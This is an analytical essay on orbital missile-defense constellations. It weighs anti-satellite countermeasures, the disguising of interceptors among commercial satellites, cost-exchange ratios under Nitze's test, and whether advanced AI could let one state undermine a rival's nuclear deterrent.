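The United States says Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for this purpose. American officials have linked the project to Cosmos-2553, which Russia launched in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 km up, where natural radiation is high. Russia said the satellite was there to test electronics. An American official replied that the radiation was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described. Some outside experts think the satellite's main job may be observing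 the Earth. Stein reports that the satellite appears to have failed.

Putting a nuclear weapon in orbit would violate the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. In April 2024, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban, and 167 countries voted for a similar one in the General Assembly that December.

Stein argues that large constellations push Russia toward nuclear weapons because it can't shoot down thousands of satellites one at a time. The argument applies better to Starlink, which keeps working with many satellites missing, than to interceptors, where an attacker may need only a local gap. A rival with few anti-satellite missiles might still see a nuclear explosion as its only option. Stein and colleagues suspect that North Korea, which announced plans for anti-satellite weapons in February 2026, might choose a nuclear warhead because using one is easier than hitting a satellite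 directly.

A state with nuclear missiles could attack the constellation with a nuclear explosion without keeping a bomb in orbit. The United States had nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on a Pacific island until the early 1970s. The response time could therefore be very short, but the explosion would also damage the rival's own satellites and those of its friends. Only a government that already expected nuclear war would be likely to accept that damage.

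### Hardening, decoys and self-defense

Defenders of Brilliant Pebbles thought the satellites would be cheap to protect. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* (1991), Canavan estimated that a moderate mix of hardening, maneuver and decoys would make attacking ordinary space-based interceptors cost two to ten times as much as defending them, and that this ratio would be three to ten times better for Brilliant Pebbles. He compared the satellites to American fighter pilots in Southeast Asia, who survived missile attacks by jamming, dropping flares and turning sharply.

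Hardening means building satellites to withstand radiation, heat and laser light. It works well against a nuclear explosion's immediate effects. Speed's figures imply that a hardened Brilliant Pebble would survive even a large warhead exploding more than about 10 km away. But hardening adds weight and does little against a direct collision.

A satellite that maneuvers forces the attacking missile to correct its course, but Speed thought Soviet radars could track the change and guide the missile to a new meeting point. The satellite is also heavier than the homing vehicle chasing it, so it needs more propellant to change course by the same amount.

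Speed and Canavan disagree most about decoys. Speed calculated that if the attacker had to hit every object, each satellite would need about 45 one-pound decoys for the two sides' costs to match, and about 110 for half the satellites within reach to survive an attack of equal cost. But the attacker might not have to hit the decoys. It could fire cheap dummy rockets in peacetime, wait for the satellites to release their decoys, and use radar over the following weeks to tell the decoys from the satellites. Canavan assumed that an attacker would have to tell them apart quickly, often with small sensors on the weapon itself.

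Canavan's position creates a problem for the rest of the missile defense. If decoys can fool an anti-satellite weapon, they can probably also fool an interceptor looking for a warhead in midcourse. He acknowledged the difficulty and hoped that particle beams, which no country has deployed, could distinguish warheads from decoys.

Interceptors could also shoot at the missiles attacking them, but an interceptor used this way can no longer stop an ICBM, so the attack has partly succeeded. Speed considered defending the interceptors with small rockets instead and concluded that each rocket would be about as complex, and so about as expensive, as another interceptor. Soviet scientists proposed fast-burning anti-satellite missiles that would give orbital interceptors very little time to respond.

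France, Germany, India and Japan are building or planning "bodyguard" satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward ‘Bodyguard’ Satellites*. These make sense for a spy satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but not for each of 27,000 interceptors. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How the U.S., Russia and China Aim to Fight the First Space* points out that the interceptors could attack satellites, so the owner could also threaten to retaliate with them. That threat would do little to stop a rival that believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent.

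### What cheap mass production can restore

In a war of attrition, mass production would give the defender a large advantage. A rival firing 75 anti-satellite missiles a year would destroy at most 75 interceptors, while the defender would be launching 5,400 replacements a year anyway. Lasers might change this in the long run. Canavan thought ground-based lasers were the most serious attrition threat because each one can attack many satellites without using up a missile.

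Mass production helps much less against an attack that opens a gap in the constellation. Replacements launched the next day would come too late, so spares would have to be in orbit already. Keeping one more interceptor within reach of Hami costs about $1.1 billion, and the rival can offset it with one more $30 million missile.

The costs would match only if an interceptor cost about $120,000, including launch. Launching a 715 kg satellite on a Falcon 9 costs more than $600,000, even at the lowest reported estimate of SpaceX's own costs. Starship might eventually be cheap enough, but the satellite itself would still have to cost less than $120,000. Automated factories would presumably make the rival's missiles cheaper too.

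China's response time therefore depends on how many anti-satellite missiles it has, which is secret. If it had to build 100 to 200 more at the rate it has made DF-26s, it would need about one to three years. Russia also has a working design, but its space industry is in decline, so it might take longer.

These estimates assume that a large attack would work, but nobody has tried one. China and Russia have each destroyed one satellite with their current ground-launched weapons, in tests they could plan for months. Hitting dozens within a few minutes would be much harder, especially after a first strike.

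A rushed response can also fail. After Reagan announced his missile defense program, Soviet engineers got less than a year to prepare Polyus, a test platform for an orbital laser weapon. When it launched in May 1987, it turned a full circle instead of a half circle, so it fired its engines in the wrong direction and fell into the Pacific.

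## What rivals would see, and when

The builder's head start, D, lasts until a rival notices the constellation and decides to react. A government loses most of this head start if it announces the project. Disguising the satellites as commercial ones might gain years, but it might also lead rivals to treat every large constellation as a weapon and respond sooner.

### What is hard to hide

Nobody could hide 27,000 satellites, though the builder could hide what they are for. Warning satellites detect rocket launches, and radars would find each new object within days.

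| Sign | How a rival could see it | How the builder could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Launches | Infrared warning satellites | Internet satellites or data centers |
| Orbits, size and brightness | Radars, telescopes, photographs from other satellites | The same |
| Intercept tests | Warning satellites see the target missile; radars may see the collision | Scientific experiments, or tests of ground-based interceptors |
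| Budgets | Public documents, spies | Secret accounts, commercial investment |
| Factories | Satellite images, orders for parts | Commercial production |
| Payload, stored propellant, software | Spies, or inspection before launch | Nothing visible to explain |

An internet satellite could work as an interceptor only if its builder put a booster inside it before launch. Software alone couldn't convert it, because Starlink's electric thrusters would take months to add the 4 km/s that an interceptor's booster accelerating at 10 g would add in about 40 seconds.

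### How trackers follow and weigh a satellite

A radar measures a satellite's distance by the time its pulse takes to return, and its speed toward or away from the radar by the pulse's change in frequency. A few minutes of measurements are enough to estimate the orbit and predict the next pass. If the satellite then turns up early or late, it has probably fired its thrusters. Telescopes track satellites by reflected sunlight, mostly near dawn and dusk, when the ground is dark but the satellite is still lit. The US military publishes a catalog of what it tracks, private companies run their own radars, and Russia and China have tracking networks too.

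Trackers can estimate a satellite's mass from the way thin air slows it down:

deceleration = ½ × drag coefficient × air density × speed² × area ÷ mass

Trackers can work out a satellite's area divided by its mass from how fast it sinks, because its orbit gives its speed and models of the atmosphere give a rough air density. At 400 km, a 715 kg satellite with 5 square meters facing forward would sink by about 200 meters a day at average solar activity. A satellite with the same area and half the mass would sink twice as fast. If photographs show the area, trackers can work out the mass. The method fails while the satellite is using its thrusters to stay up, as Starlinks often do.

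Even an accurate mass would do little to help trackers tell an interceptor from a Starlink satellite. Falcon 9 loads suggest that a Starlink can weigh about 0.6 to 0.7 tonnes, almost the same as the interceptor in the Hami example. Trackers also can't tell from the total mass whether it is propellant or batteries.

### China's orbital interceptor test

In October 2026 a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). Chinese state media had said the satellite was for experiments on the space environment. The public learned of the test about five weeks later, from anonymous sources, and nobody outside government knows whether the projectile hit.

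Commercial trackers had followed Shiyan-33 for months without identifying a weapon. After the news broke, the radar company LeoLabs reviewed its data and found minor signs of odd behavior on September 2 and October 27. It told Axios that these were not enough to establish a link to the test (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). Other observers noticed that the satellite's path lined up with a missile launch from Taiyuan on October 31, but they couldn't confirm a connection either.

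Photographs helped only a little. *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) describes images that the company Vantor took from about 50 km away in August and November. They show steerable thrusters, which are useful for a weapon but also for many other things, and no clear sign of a launcher. One description compared the satellite's size to an SUV and another to a bus. It measures 10 meters between the tips of its solar panels, but each panel is about 3.5 meters long, so the body is probably only about 3 meters across.

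American intelligence evidently knew more. Adm. Sam Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, confirmed on December 5 that China had used a weapon from orbit and said it had tried to mask the test with a launch from the ground (Altman, 2026, *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America’s Top Commander*). It is now unclear whether the ground-launched missile was a target, a distraction or both. A state could probably disguise one test from the public, but an interceptor program would need a dozen or more, and each would give a rival's intelligence service another chance to notice.

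### Commercial satellites with military payloads

SpaceX already makes a military version of Starlink called Starshield. The Next Web's *SpaceX wins a $2.29bn Space Force contract for the Golden Dome backbone* says Starshield adds encrypted links, missile-warning sensors and target-tracking payloads. The $2.29 billion contract pays for a network to carry data from warning satellites to interceptors, with a working prototype due by the end of 2027. Within four days, SpaceX won another contract, worth $4.16 billion, for satellites that track aircraft and missiles, according to The Next Web.

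SpaceX is also one of the 12 companies developing interceptors listed in the Washington Examiner's *Space Force doles out contracts for space-based interceptors* (2026). Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) concludes that SpaceX is now building nearly every layer of the shield. But the Space Force also uses other suppliers. Its *Golden Dome for America* page announces an order for 36 more missile-tracking satellites from L3Harris and Sierra Space, for about $1.75 billion.

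Tracking and relay satellites also help with ordinary warning and limited defense, so a state can justify them without any plan to disarm a rival. Once they were in place, the state would need to add only the interceptors, and a rival that waited to see interceptors would have less time to respond.

A small constellation of interceptors would be easiest to hide among Starlinks. SpaceX plans 42,000 Starlinks. If 27,000 of them were really interceptors, the internet service would lose nearly two-thirds of its satellites, and customers would notice. The 10,000 interceptors meant to stop missiles that survive a first strike would replace less than a quarter of the satellites.

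### A million data centers

On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved Starmind, SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites that would work as data centers. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, 10% by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Eight other companies have similar plans, though the FCC has approved only SpaceX's.

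The satellites would be poor places to hide boost-phase interceptors. They will be 70 to 75 meters across and orbit at 500 to 1,002 km, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Hami's missiles burn out at an altitude of about 200 km. A 4 km/s interceptor can travel only 640 km before then, so it couldn't reach them in time from any orbit above 840 km.

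The data centers would also be out of range of any given missile field for most of the day. To stay in sunlight, many would follow dawn–dusk orbits, which form a ring above the line between day and night. The Earth turns beneath the ring, so a given missile field passes under it twice a day. An interceptor at 500 km would have to descend 300 km, leaving it a sideways reach of about 565 km. China's missile field at Hami would be within that distance of the ring for about an hour on each pass, and China could retaliate at some other time.

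Rivals have more reason to worry about the factories and rockets. To meet the FCC's deadlines between 2035 and 2038, SpaceX would have to launch about 133,000 satellites a year. At that rate, it could launch as many satellites as the Hami constellation has in two and a half months. Nobody knows whether SpaceX will meet the deadlines, and its factories would need new production lines for boosters and seekers. But a builder with that much capacity could do most of its preparation openly, for commercial reasons, so rivals would have only the last stage as a warning.

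### The satellite that lost its projectile

The outside of a satellite may reveal little about what it can do. For example, the Near Field Infrared Experiment (NFIRE), a satellite from the 2000s, was meant to study missiles at close range. The US Missile Defense Agency originally planned for it to release a kill vehicle carrying a sensor, which would fly close to a target missile. Agency officials later acknowledged that the kill vehicle would probably have hit the missile by accident, according to SpaceNews.

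A senior US official called the project "crossing the Rubicon into space weaponization." Lewis (2004), in *NFIRE Gets Some Bad Press*, thought that was overstated, because without a main rocket stage the kill vehicle couldn't have caught a missile under realistic conditions. The agency dropped the kill vehicle in the summer of 2004. Stein and colleagues say this came after critics called it a stepping stone to space-based interceptors, while Arms Control Wonk's *NFIRE Kill Vehicle Finally Dead. Really* (2005) quotes a report that attributed the decision to technical risk. Both explanations could be true.

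NFIRE went into orbit in 2007 with a German laser communications terminal in place of the projectile, and operated until 2015. It was still connected to weapons. The Missile Defense Agency's *Near Field InfraRed Experiment (NFIRE)* (2013) gives the satellite's main purpose as collecting data to help boost-phase interceptors find a missile's body within its plume and home in on it.

A foreign radar operator would have struggled to tell whether the 494 kg satellite contained a laser terminal or a kill vehicle. Russia and China could find out from American budget documents, congressional complaints and the trade press. The United States would have to shut off all of these sources to disguise a much larger program. China could disguise one more easily because its military budget is secret and it has no comparable press.

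### Do rivals wait for proof?

Chinese and Russian officials haven't given Starlink the benefit of the doubt, which suggests that ambiguity about a commercial constellation's purpose may not delay their response. In 2022, Chinese military researchers led by Ren Yuanzhen called for ways to disable or destroy Starlink satellites. That October, a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a UN committee that commercial satellites used in war could be legitimate targets for retaliation. This doesn't show that they suspected hidden interceptors, because both were reacting to Starlink's military value as a communications network, which Ukraine's army had just demonstrated. But that value was enough for them to start discussing attacks on it.

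In September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, said the United States had weapons in orbit, but refused to describe them. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation thought he might mean jammers, according to Smith's *Meink* (2026). Song Zhongping, a former Chinese army instructor, called the weapons an "open secret" in Geo News' *China warns against space 'battlefield' after US says weapons deployed* (2026). If Chinese planners thought the same, they had already assumed the weapons were there before Washington admitted it.

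Vorontsov said in October that Golden Dome would put strike weapons in space in the very near future, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026). That is much sooner than the program's plan, which has no interceptor purchases before 2030.

Song, who doesn't speak for the government, also said that whether China put weapons in space would depend entirely on whether the United States did. This seems to be an exception because it sounds like a policy of waiting, but Shiyan-33 had already been in orbit for almost six months.

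Public statements are weak evidence of what governments believe. Russia and China have wanted a treaty against weapons in space for about 20 years, so they gain from making American plans sound imminent. Samson expects them to use Meink's statement to justify weapons programs of their own. Song accuses the United States of exaggerating Chinese threats to justify its buildup (Deng, 2026, *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats*). Still, these reactions fit early suspicion better than a willingness to wait. A disguise might hide when the interceptors will be ready, but it probably won't persuade either government that it has nothing to prepare for.

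### Inspections, declarations and orbit limits

A state that really was launching data centers would have reason to prove it, but existing law offers little help. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons doesn't cover interceptors. A UN convention in force since 1976 requires states to register each satellite's orbit and general function, but a description as vague as the one for Shiyan-33 would satisfy it.

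Inspection before launch would be far more convincing. The booster makes up more than half of an interceptor's mass, so an inspector with an X-ray machine could hardly miss it. Inspectors could also check just a sample of loads. If one load in ten carried interceptors, checking 30 at random would give them a 96% chance of finding at least one. Permission would be hard to get, because companies would have to show foreign inspectors their designs and the military would have to show them Starshield. Inspections also wouldn't cover satellites already in orbit.

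Limits on orbits would be easier to check, since radars can track satellites without anyone's permission. A rule that kept large constellations above 840 km would prevent 4 km/s interceptors from reaching missiles launched from Hami, but it would also force Starlink up to altitudes where debris stays in orbit for decades. Faster interceptors could still work from higher up, and satellites could descend in a crisis. The descent would take weeks or months with electric thrusters, so the rule would give rivals some warning, but not the years they would need to develop a new missile.

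A diplomatic agreement on space weapons isn't close. The space lawyer Laetitia Cesari told AFP that Russia and China want to ban placing weapons in space, while Western states prefer to define responsible behavior.

### How much warning to expect

Rivals would know about a program built openly from the first day. China and Russia condemned Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025, less than four months after President Trump's order. A rival might still wait to see whether Congress funds the program before paying for a response, but it wouldn't have to invent one. Soviet scientists published a list of countermeasures to Reagan's program in 1986, and Stein and colleagues cite reports that Chinese officials planned to follow the same approach. Allowing a rival up to two years to decide on a response seems reasonable.

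Suppose a rival needs one year to recognize the evidence of a disguised build and act on it. A delay that long is plausible, since outside analysts took more than a year to find China's silo fields in open desert. The year would start with the first intercept tests if the rival was alert, but only when bulk launches began if it accepted the builder's explanation of the tests. The table applies these assumptions to the ten-year schedule without advanced AI and the 3.3-year schedule with AI and highly automated industry.

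| Build | Rival decides, ten-year schedule | Warning left | Rival decides, 3.3-year schedule | Warning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Year 0 to 2 | 8 to 10 years | Year 0 to 2 | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| Disguised | Year 4 to 8 | 2 to 6 years | Year 1.3 to 3.6 | None to 2 years |

In the worst case for the rival, the builder finishes about three months before the rival decides to react. This would require the builder to hide a large seeker and booster industry from foreign intelligence and explain away its tests. Automated factories might help because fewer people could leak the secret, but they would also give hackers more to steal.

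The figures for a disguised build also assume that the rival waits for evidence of interceptors. If it reacted to the launch pads and satellite factories instead, it could decide to respond before the first test, and the disguise would gain the builder little or nothing.

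## Comparing the two speeds when both sides have AI

A constellation of 27,000 interceptors might take ten years to build without advanced AI, or 3.3 years with AI engineers and highly automated factories. The estimates of rivals' response times assumed ordinary engineers and factories. But AI that can design an interceptor can also design a missile, so a fair comparison should assume that rivals have AI engineers and highly automated factories too.

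Suppose the builder works openly and the rival decides to respond after one year. Making 100 to 200 anti-satellite missiles takes two years, the middle of the earlier range. Fielding 50 fast-burn missiles takes seven years: two for design, three for testing, one to set up a production line, and one to make the missiles. AI speeds up each stage by as much as it speeds up the same stage of the interceptor program. The table counts years from the builder's decision.

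| Who has advanced AI | Constellation ready | Anti-satellite missiles ready | Fast-burn missiles ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Both, with today's factories | 5.8 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Both, with automated factories | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Both, but the rival gets it three years later | 3.3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Only the builder | 3.3 | 3 | 8 |

When both sides have the same AI, the fast-burn missiles are ready either before the constellation or about five months after it. If only the builder has the AI, the constellation is ready almost five years before the fast-burn missiles. Anti-satellite missiles would still be ready four months before the constellation, but nobody has tried an attack on that scale. So if the rival can't count on shooting down satellites, a builder that alone has advanced AI could have years in which its defense might work.

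A short lead in AI makes almost no difference, because a rival seven months behind would have comparable AI before the end of the year it spends deciding on a response. Disguising the build could gain the builder more time. If both sides had automated factories but the rival decided to respond only on the day the constellation was finished, its anti-satellite missiles would take another six months and its fast-burn missiles 2.7 years.

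Both sides can keep building after the constellation is in place, so one that is large enough on its first day may be too small a year later. Whether the builder can stay ahead depends on how much each side's additions cost.

### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, set the usual standard for missile defense in a speech on February 20, 1985. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010), he said the United States would deploy missile defenses only if they were feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding to the defense had to cost less than the additional offense needed to overcome it. If adding to the defense costs more, the attacker can restore its deterrent for less than the defender spends to weaken it.

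The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam, who wrote a week later that the Soviets were already arguing they would have to build more ICBMs if Reagan's program went ahead.

Some officials disliked the test. In *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)*, Ikle complained to the defense secretary that it required an advance guarantee against countermeasures "we have only imagined". Another memorandum from the period, since published by the State Department, describes a compromise that kept the test but removed specific cost comparisons from policy guidance, to avoid a simple comparison between the price of an American interceptor and that of a Soviet warhead. Outside government, the Heritage Foundation argued in *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* that technology and costs change,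 so an unfavorable ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the program.

Ikle was right that a government shouldn't abandon a defense just because someone can think of a countermeasure. But building more missiles is a real countermeasure, and North Korea has already flown a missile that burns much faster than its predecessor. The Heritage Foundation's point is stronger today, because AI could change costs greatly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large enough lead could reverse the cost ratio.

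### What one more missile costs each side

For each missile the rival adds at Hami, the defender needs about 250 more interceptors in orbit. At Stein and colleagues' best-case price of $1.3 million each, those interceptors cost $325 million before launch. Stein and colleagues also derive a price of about $12 million per satellite from Booz Allen Hamilton's proposal, by subtracting launch from the $25 billion total and dividing by 2,000 satellites. At that price, the 250 interceptors cost $3 billion before launch. An extra satellite should cost less than $12 million, because that figure includes a share of development. But Wright thinks the satellites would have to be much heavier than Booz Allen's, which could raise the cost.

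China doesn't publish the price of its missiles. The American Physical Society estimates that an additional ICBM would cost $20 million, based on an American one. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, puts the cost of a silo for an American ground-based interceptor at about $21 million. A missile and its silo would therefore cost about $41 million. The table uses $50 million, which probably favors the builder, since Chinese labor and construction are presumably cheaper.

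| Price per interceptor | Cost to counter one missile | Builder's spending for each dollar the rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million (best case, without launch) | $325 million | $6.50 |
| $4.3 million (best case, with launch) | $1.1 billion | $22 |
| $12 million (from Booz Allen's proposal) | $3 billion | $60 |
| $22 million (Congressional Budget Office average) | $5.5 billion | $110 |

The defense fails Nitze's test at every price in the table, and replacement costs make the result worse. Interceptors last about five years, so the builder would have to buy four sets over 20 years, while a missile in a silo can last for decades.

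Shooting down satellites to open a gap in the constellation may be cheaper for the rival than adding a missile. At the $4.3 million price, the cost ratio favors the attacker by 36 to 1 for opening a gap, compared with 22 to 1 for adding a missile.

### How much a head start is worth

A builder can afford an unfavorable ratio if its industry is much larger than the rival's. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. More generally, if output doubles every T years and the builder is L years ahead, then:

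builder's output ÷ rival's output = 2^(L/T)

This assumes that both sides start from the same size and grow at the same rate. To find the lead needed to outspend the rival by a given ratio, we can turn the formula around:

lead needed = T × log₂(cost ratio)

If output doubles every year, a ratio of 6.5 to 1 requires a lead of 2.7 years, because output takes that long to grow 6.5-fold. A ratio of 60 to 1 requires 5.9 years. If the rival starts with twice as much industry, the builder needs one more doubling, so the required lead grows by one doubling time, T. The next table shows the required lead under different assumptions.

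| Assumptions | Lead needed at $1.3 million each | Lead needed at $12 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 190-second burn, yearly doubling, equal starting size | 2.7 years | 5.9 years |
| Missiles burn for 100 seconds | 4.9 years | 8.1 years |
| Output doubles every six months | 1.4 years | 3.0 years |
| Output doubles every 20 months | 4.5 years | 9.8 years |
| Rival starts with twice the industry | 3.7 years | 6.9 years |
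| 100-second burn, 20-month doubling and a rival twice the size | 9.9 years | 15.2 years |

Binder gets the 20-month doubling for an automated economy that reinvests half its output and consumes the rest.

Faster growth helps whichever side is ahead. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months. If output doubles every year, that lead gives the United States only 1.5 times China's production. Output would have to double about every 2.6 months for the same lead to give it 6.5 times China's production, which is faster than any of Binder's estimates.

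The formula also overstates the value of an early lead, because growth starts slowly. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time. A builder three years ahead at the start would therefore have less than 1.7 times the rival's electricity, whereas the formula gives it eight times the rival's output. Seeker and rocket factories could grow much faster than the power supply. But the builder's advantage grows only gradually over the years of its lead, and the rival can spend those years making missiles in its existing factories.

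### Where this calculation breaks down

Nitze's test applies to each additional missile, but the builder must first counter the missiles that already exist. The hardware for the first 27,300 interceptors would cost about $35 billion even at the best-case price, and China wouldn't have to add anything at Hami until most of those interceptors were in orbit.

Greater spending power alone doesn't show that the United States could defend itself against Russia. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, according to an interview published by 80,000 Hours, so the United States could already outspend Russia by the 6.5 to 1 required at $1.3 million per interceptor, even without a lead in AI. But Russia would still have its existing missiles, its submarines and several weapons that a boost-phase defense can't stop.

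Where China puts new missiles also matters, because each one requires 250 more interceptors only if it goes into a field where the defense has none to spare. If China built a new field of 110 silos more than about 1,300 km from Hami, those missiles would face different interceptors already in orbit, and the defender might not have to buy any more. So China would do better to enlarge its existing fields.

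A successful first strike would change the ratio even more. If it destroyed 280 of every 300 missiles in silos, the rival would have to add 15 missiles to gain one survivor. Each new missile would then cost the builder about $22 million in interceptors instead of $325 million. The builder would also have to destroy the new silo, and if that took one $50 million missile, the total would be about $72 million, not much more than the rival had spent. This is the cheapest way to achieve a disarming defense, but it fails if the rival launches on warning or puts its new missiles on trucks and submarines.

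With lasers, the defense would not need more interceptors each time a rival added missiles. A laser that needed 5 to 20 seconds per target could in principle destroy 8 to 32 missiles in the 160 seconds available over Hami, so the builder might not need to add anything to counter a few extra missiles. This assumes the missiles stay within range for the full 160 seconds, and no country has a laser anywhere near powerful enough.

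### The case for $200,000 interceptors

Pimpale makes the strongest case that AI could overcome the cost problem. He expects AI-assisted research to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. In his shorter article, he imagines interceptors that cost $100,000 and enemy missiles that still cost $1 million, and concludes that building more interceptors would then be rational.

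That example compares one interceptor with one missile. If each missile requires 250 interceptors in orbit, the builder would pay $25 million to counter a $1 million missile and would still fail Nitze's test.

Pimpale's longer version is more convincing. It has 100,000 interceptors that cost about $100,000 each to make and another $100,000 each to launch, or $20 billion in total. Countering one more missile at Hami would then cost $50 million, the same as the missile itself costs in the table above. By Stein and colleagues' method, about 400 of the interceptors would be within reach of Hami, nearly four for each missile there. But Pimpale assumes a far worse ratio of 10,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile, so he expects the same constellation to handle only ten missiles fired from one place.

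Pimpale's argument is weakest on price. He starts from an old estimate for Brilliant Pebbles of $0.88 million to $1.47 million per interceptor in today's money, then guesses that mass production and AI would reduce it to between $50,000 and $200,000. He also assumes that launches on a fully reusable Starship would cost $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,600 on a Falcon 9 today.

He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost is intellectual work. Research and development make up 28 to 48% of their spending, and overheads another 21 to 22%. The remaining 31 to 51% goes on making and launching rockets. If AI made research and overheads free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production.

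Pimpale replies that expensive components also contain a lot of intellectual work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But he attributes much of the difference to low production volumes, and a program that made 100,000 interceptors would have a low research cost per interceptor even without AI. Nitze's test depends on the cost of each additional interceptor, which AI may reduce much less than it reduces the cost of designing the first one.

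The argument also requires the rival's costs to stay the same. If the rival used AI to cut the cost of its missile from $50 million to $5 million, the ratio would return to 10 to 1 in the rival's favor.

Even with all his assumptions, Pimpale considers a defense against an intact arsenal implausible. He thinks a defense against a few dozen warheads that survive a first strike is plausible after three to five years of construction, so the strongest case for the builder still depends on a successful first strike.

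### Firing sooner and telling decoys apart

AI's most obvious contribution to a boost-phase defense is to shorten the release time. Each second saved gives the interceptor another second to fly, but a rival can cancel that gain by making its missile burn out one second sooner. If a defender allows 75 seconds for release, AI might save at most 45, because the missile still takes 30 seconds to climb above the clouds. A rival that replaced 190-second missiles with 100-second ones would cut the interceptor's flight time by 90 seconds.

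Wright doubts that the defender should try for the full saving, because firing that early could waste an interceptor on a missile that posed no serious threat. He also points out that a missile can maneuver to make an interceptor use up its propellant. AI could help a rival design those maneuvers, and if they needed only new guidance software, existing missiles could use them long before a new booster was ready.

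AI that could tell warheads from decoys would help the builder much more. A midcourse defense needs only about 13 interceptors in orbit for each missile. At $1.3 million each, they cost $17 million, or $56 million including launch. If a missile releases one warhead and 19 decoys that the defender can't tell apart, the hardware cost rises to about $340 million. An orbital defense could therefore pass Nitze's test, or come close, if it could identify the decoys and each missile carried only one warhead.

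In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a good reason to doubt that AI will learn to tell warheads from decoys by recognizing patterns. The system would need large, reliable sets of data on enemy decoys. Rivals have every reason to hide that data, and they could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

A laser might avoid this problem. Pimpale describes firing a pulse at each object to vaporize a little of its surface. The vapor would push a light decoy slightly off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. The pulse would need much less energy than destroying a missile does. A rival could use heavier decoys, but each missile would carry fewer of them. Pimpale considers such lasers promising but risky to rely on.

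If midcourse interceptors worked, the builder might prefer to base them on the ground. Ground-based interceptors don't orbit to the far side of the world, and Pimpale thinks AI could cut their price from $70 million to about $3 million.

### Hiding, finding and hacking

AI could also help the builder find submarines and mobile launchers for a first strike, which would leave fewer missiles for the defense to face. Pimpale considers mobile launchers the easier target, because radar satellites can already image objects the size of a truck. But a rival could cover remote roads with metal mesh and fabric within weeks or months. The builder might then look for engine exhaust leaking through the covers, and the rival might switch to sealed tunnels or electric trucks. Covering the roads would be far quicker than building a satellite network, though the tunnels or electric trucks would be expensive.

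Submarines are harder to find. Pimpale suggests combining radar satellites that look for faint wakes with lasers that can detect a submarine within 200 meters of the surface in clear weather. He concedes that satellites would reveal a submarine only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow it. Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and that a rival could play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers as decoys.

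An undetected submarine might be less of a problem for the defense than Pimpale assumes. He says a submarine can fire about one missile a minute. Orbital motion brings new interceptors overhead in about 200 seconds, so each group of interceptors would face only three or four missiles. A rival could overcome this by firing from several submarines close together, although they would be easier to find that way.

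The builder might use cyberattacks to delay the rival's retaliation, and the rival might use them to disable the constellation. Thousands of identical satellites would run the same software, so one flaw could affect them all, and the rival would only need them to fail for a few minutes. But both sides would struggle to test their attacks. Winter-Levy notes that an attacker can't test malware on a real nuclear command network without appearing to start a war, and the same would be true of a rival testing an attack on the interceptors. He considers it an open question whether AI will help hackers or defenders more.

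### Winter-Levy and Lalwani on adaptation

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI was unlikely to end mutual assured destruction. In the interview, Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. They expect those states to adapt in time in most cases. The attacker has to defeat every part of the rival's force at once, while the rival can often protect itself with fairly simple technology. Missile defenses also take years to build, and rivals can see them being built.

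The timetable at the start of this section supports them on the satellites, provided that the rival's AI isn't years behind. But some responses, such as a fast-burn booster, aren't simple. The history they cite also shows that states can be slow to respond. From about the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union took a long time to make them quieter, though Winter-Levy says this never gave the United States a disarming first strike.

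Winter-Levy also identifies a gap in the argument from visibility. If AI suddenly became much better at finding submarines and mobile launchers in data the United States already collects, other countries might not know. If the defense depended on a first strike, rivals watching the constellation might correctly judge that it was too small to stop their whole force, without realizing how few of their missiles would survive the strike.

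Lalwani accepts that very fast progress in AI could change the conclusion. Even then, Winter-Levy expects testing, bureaucracy and politics to delay the use of AI. Pimpale replies that the attacker's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next. That is plausible for software and image analysis, but less convincing for interceptors, because once they are in orbit the builder can update their software but not their rockets. If the rival's missiles burned out sooner, the builder would have to launch a larger constellation.

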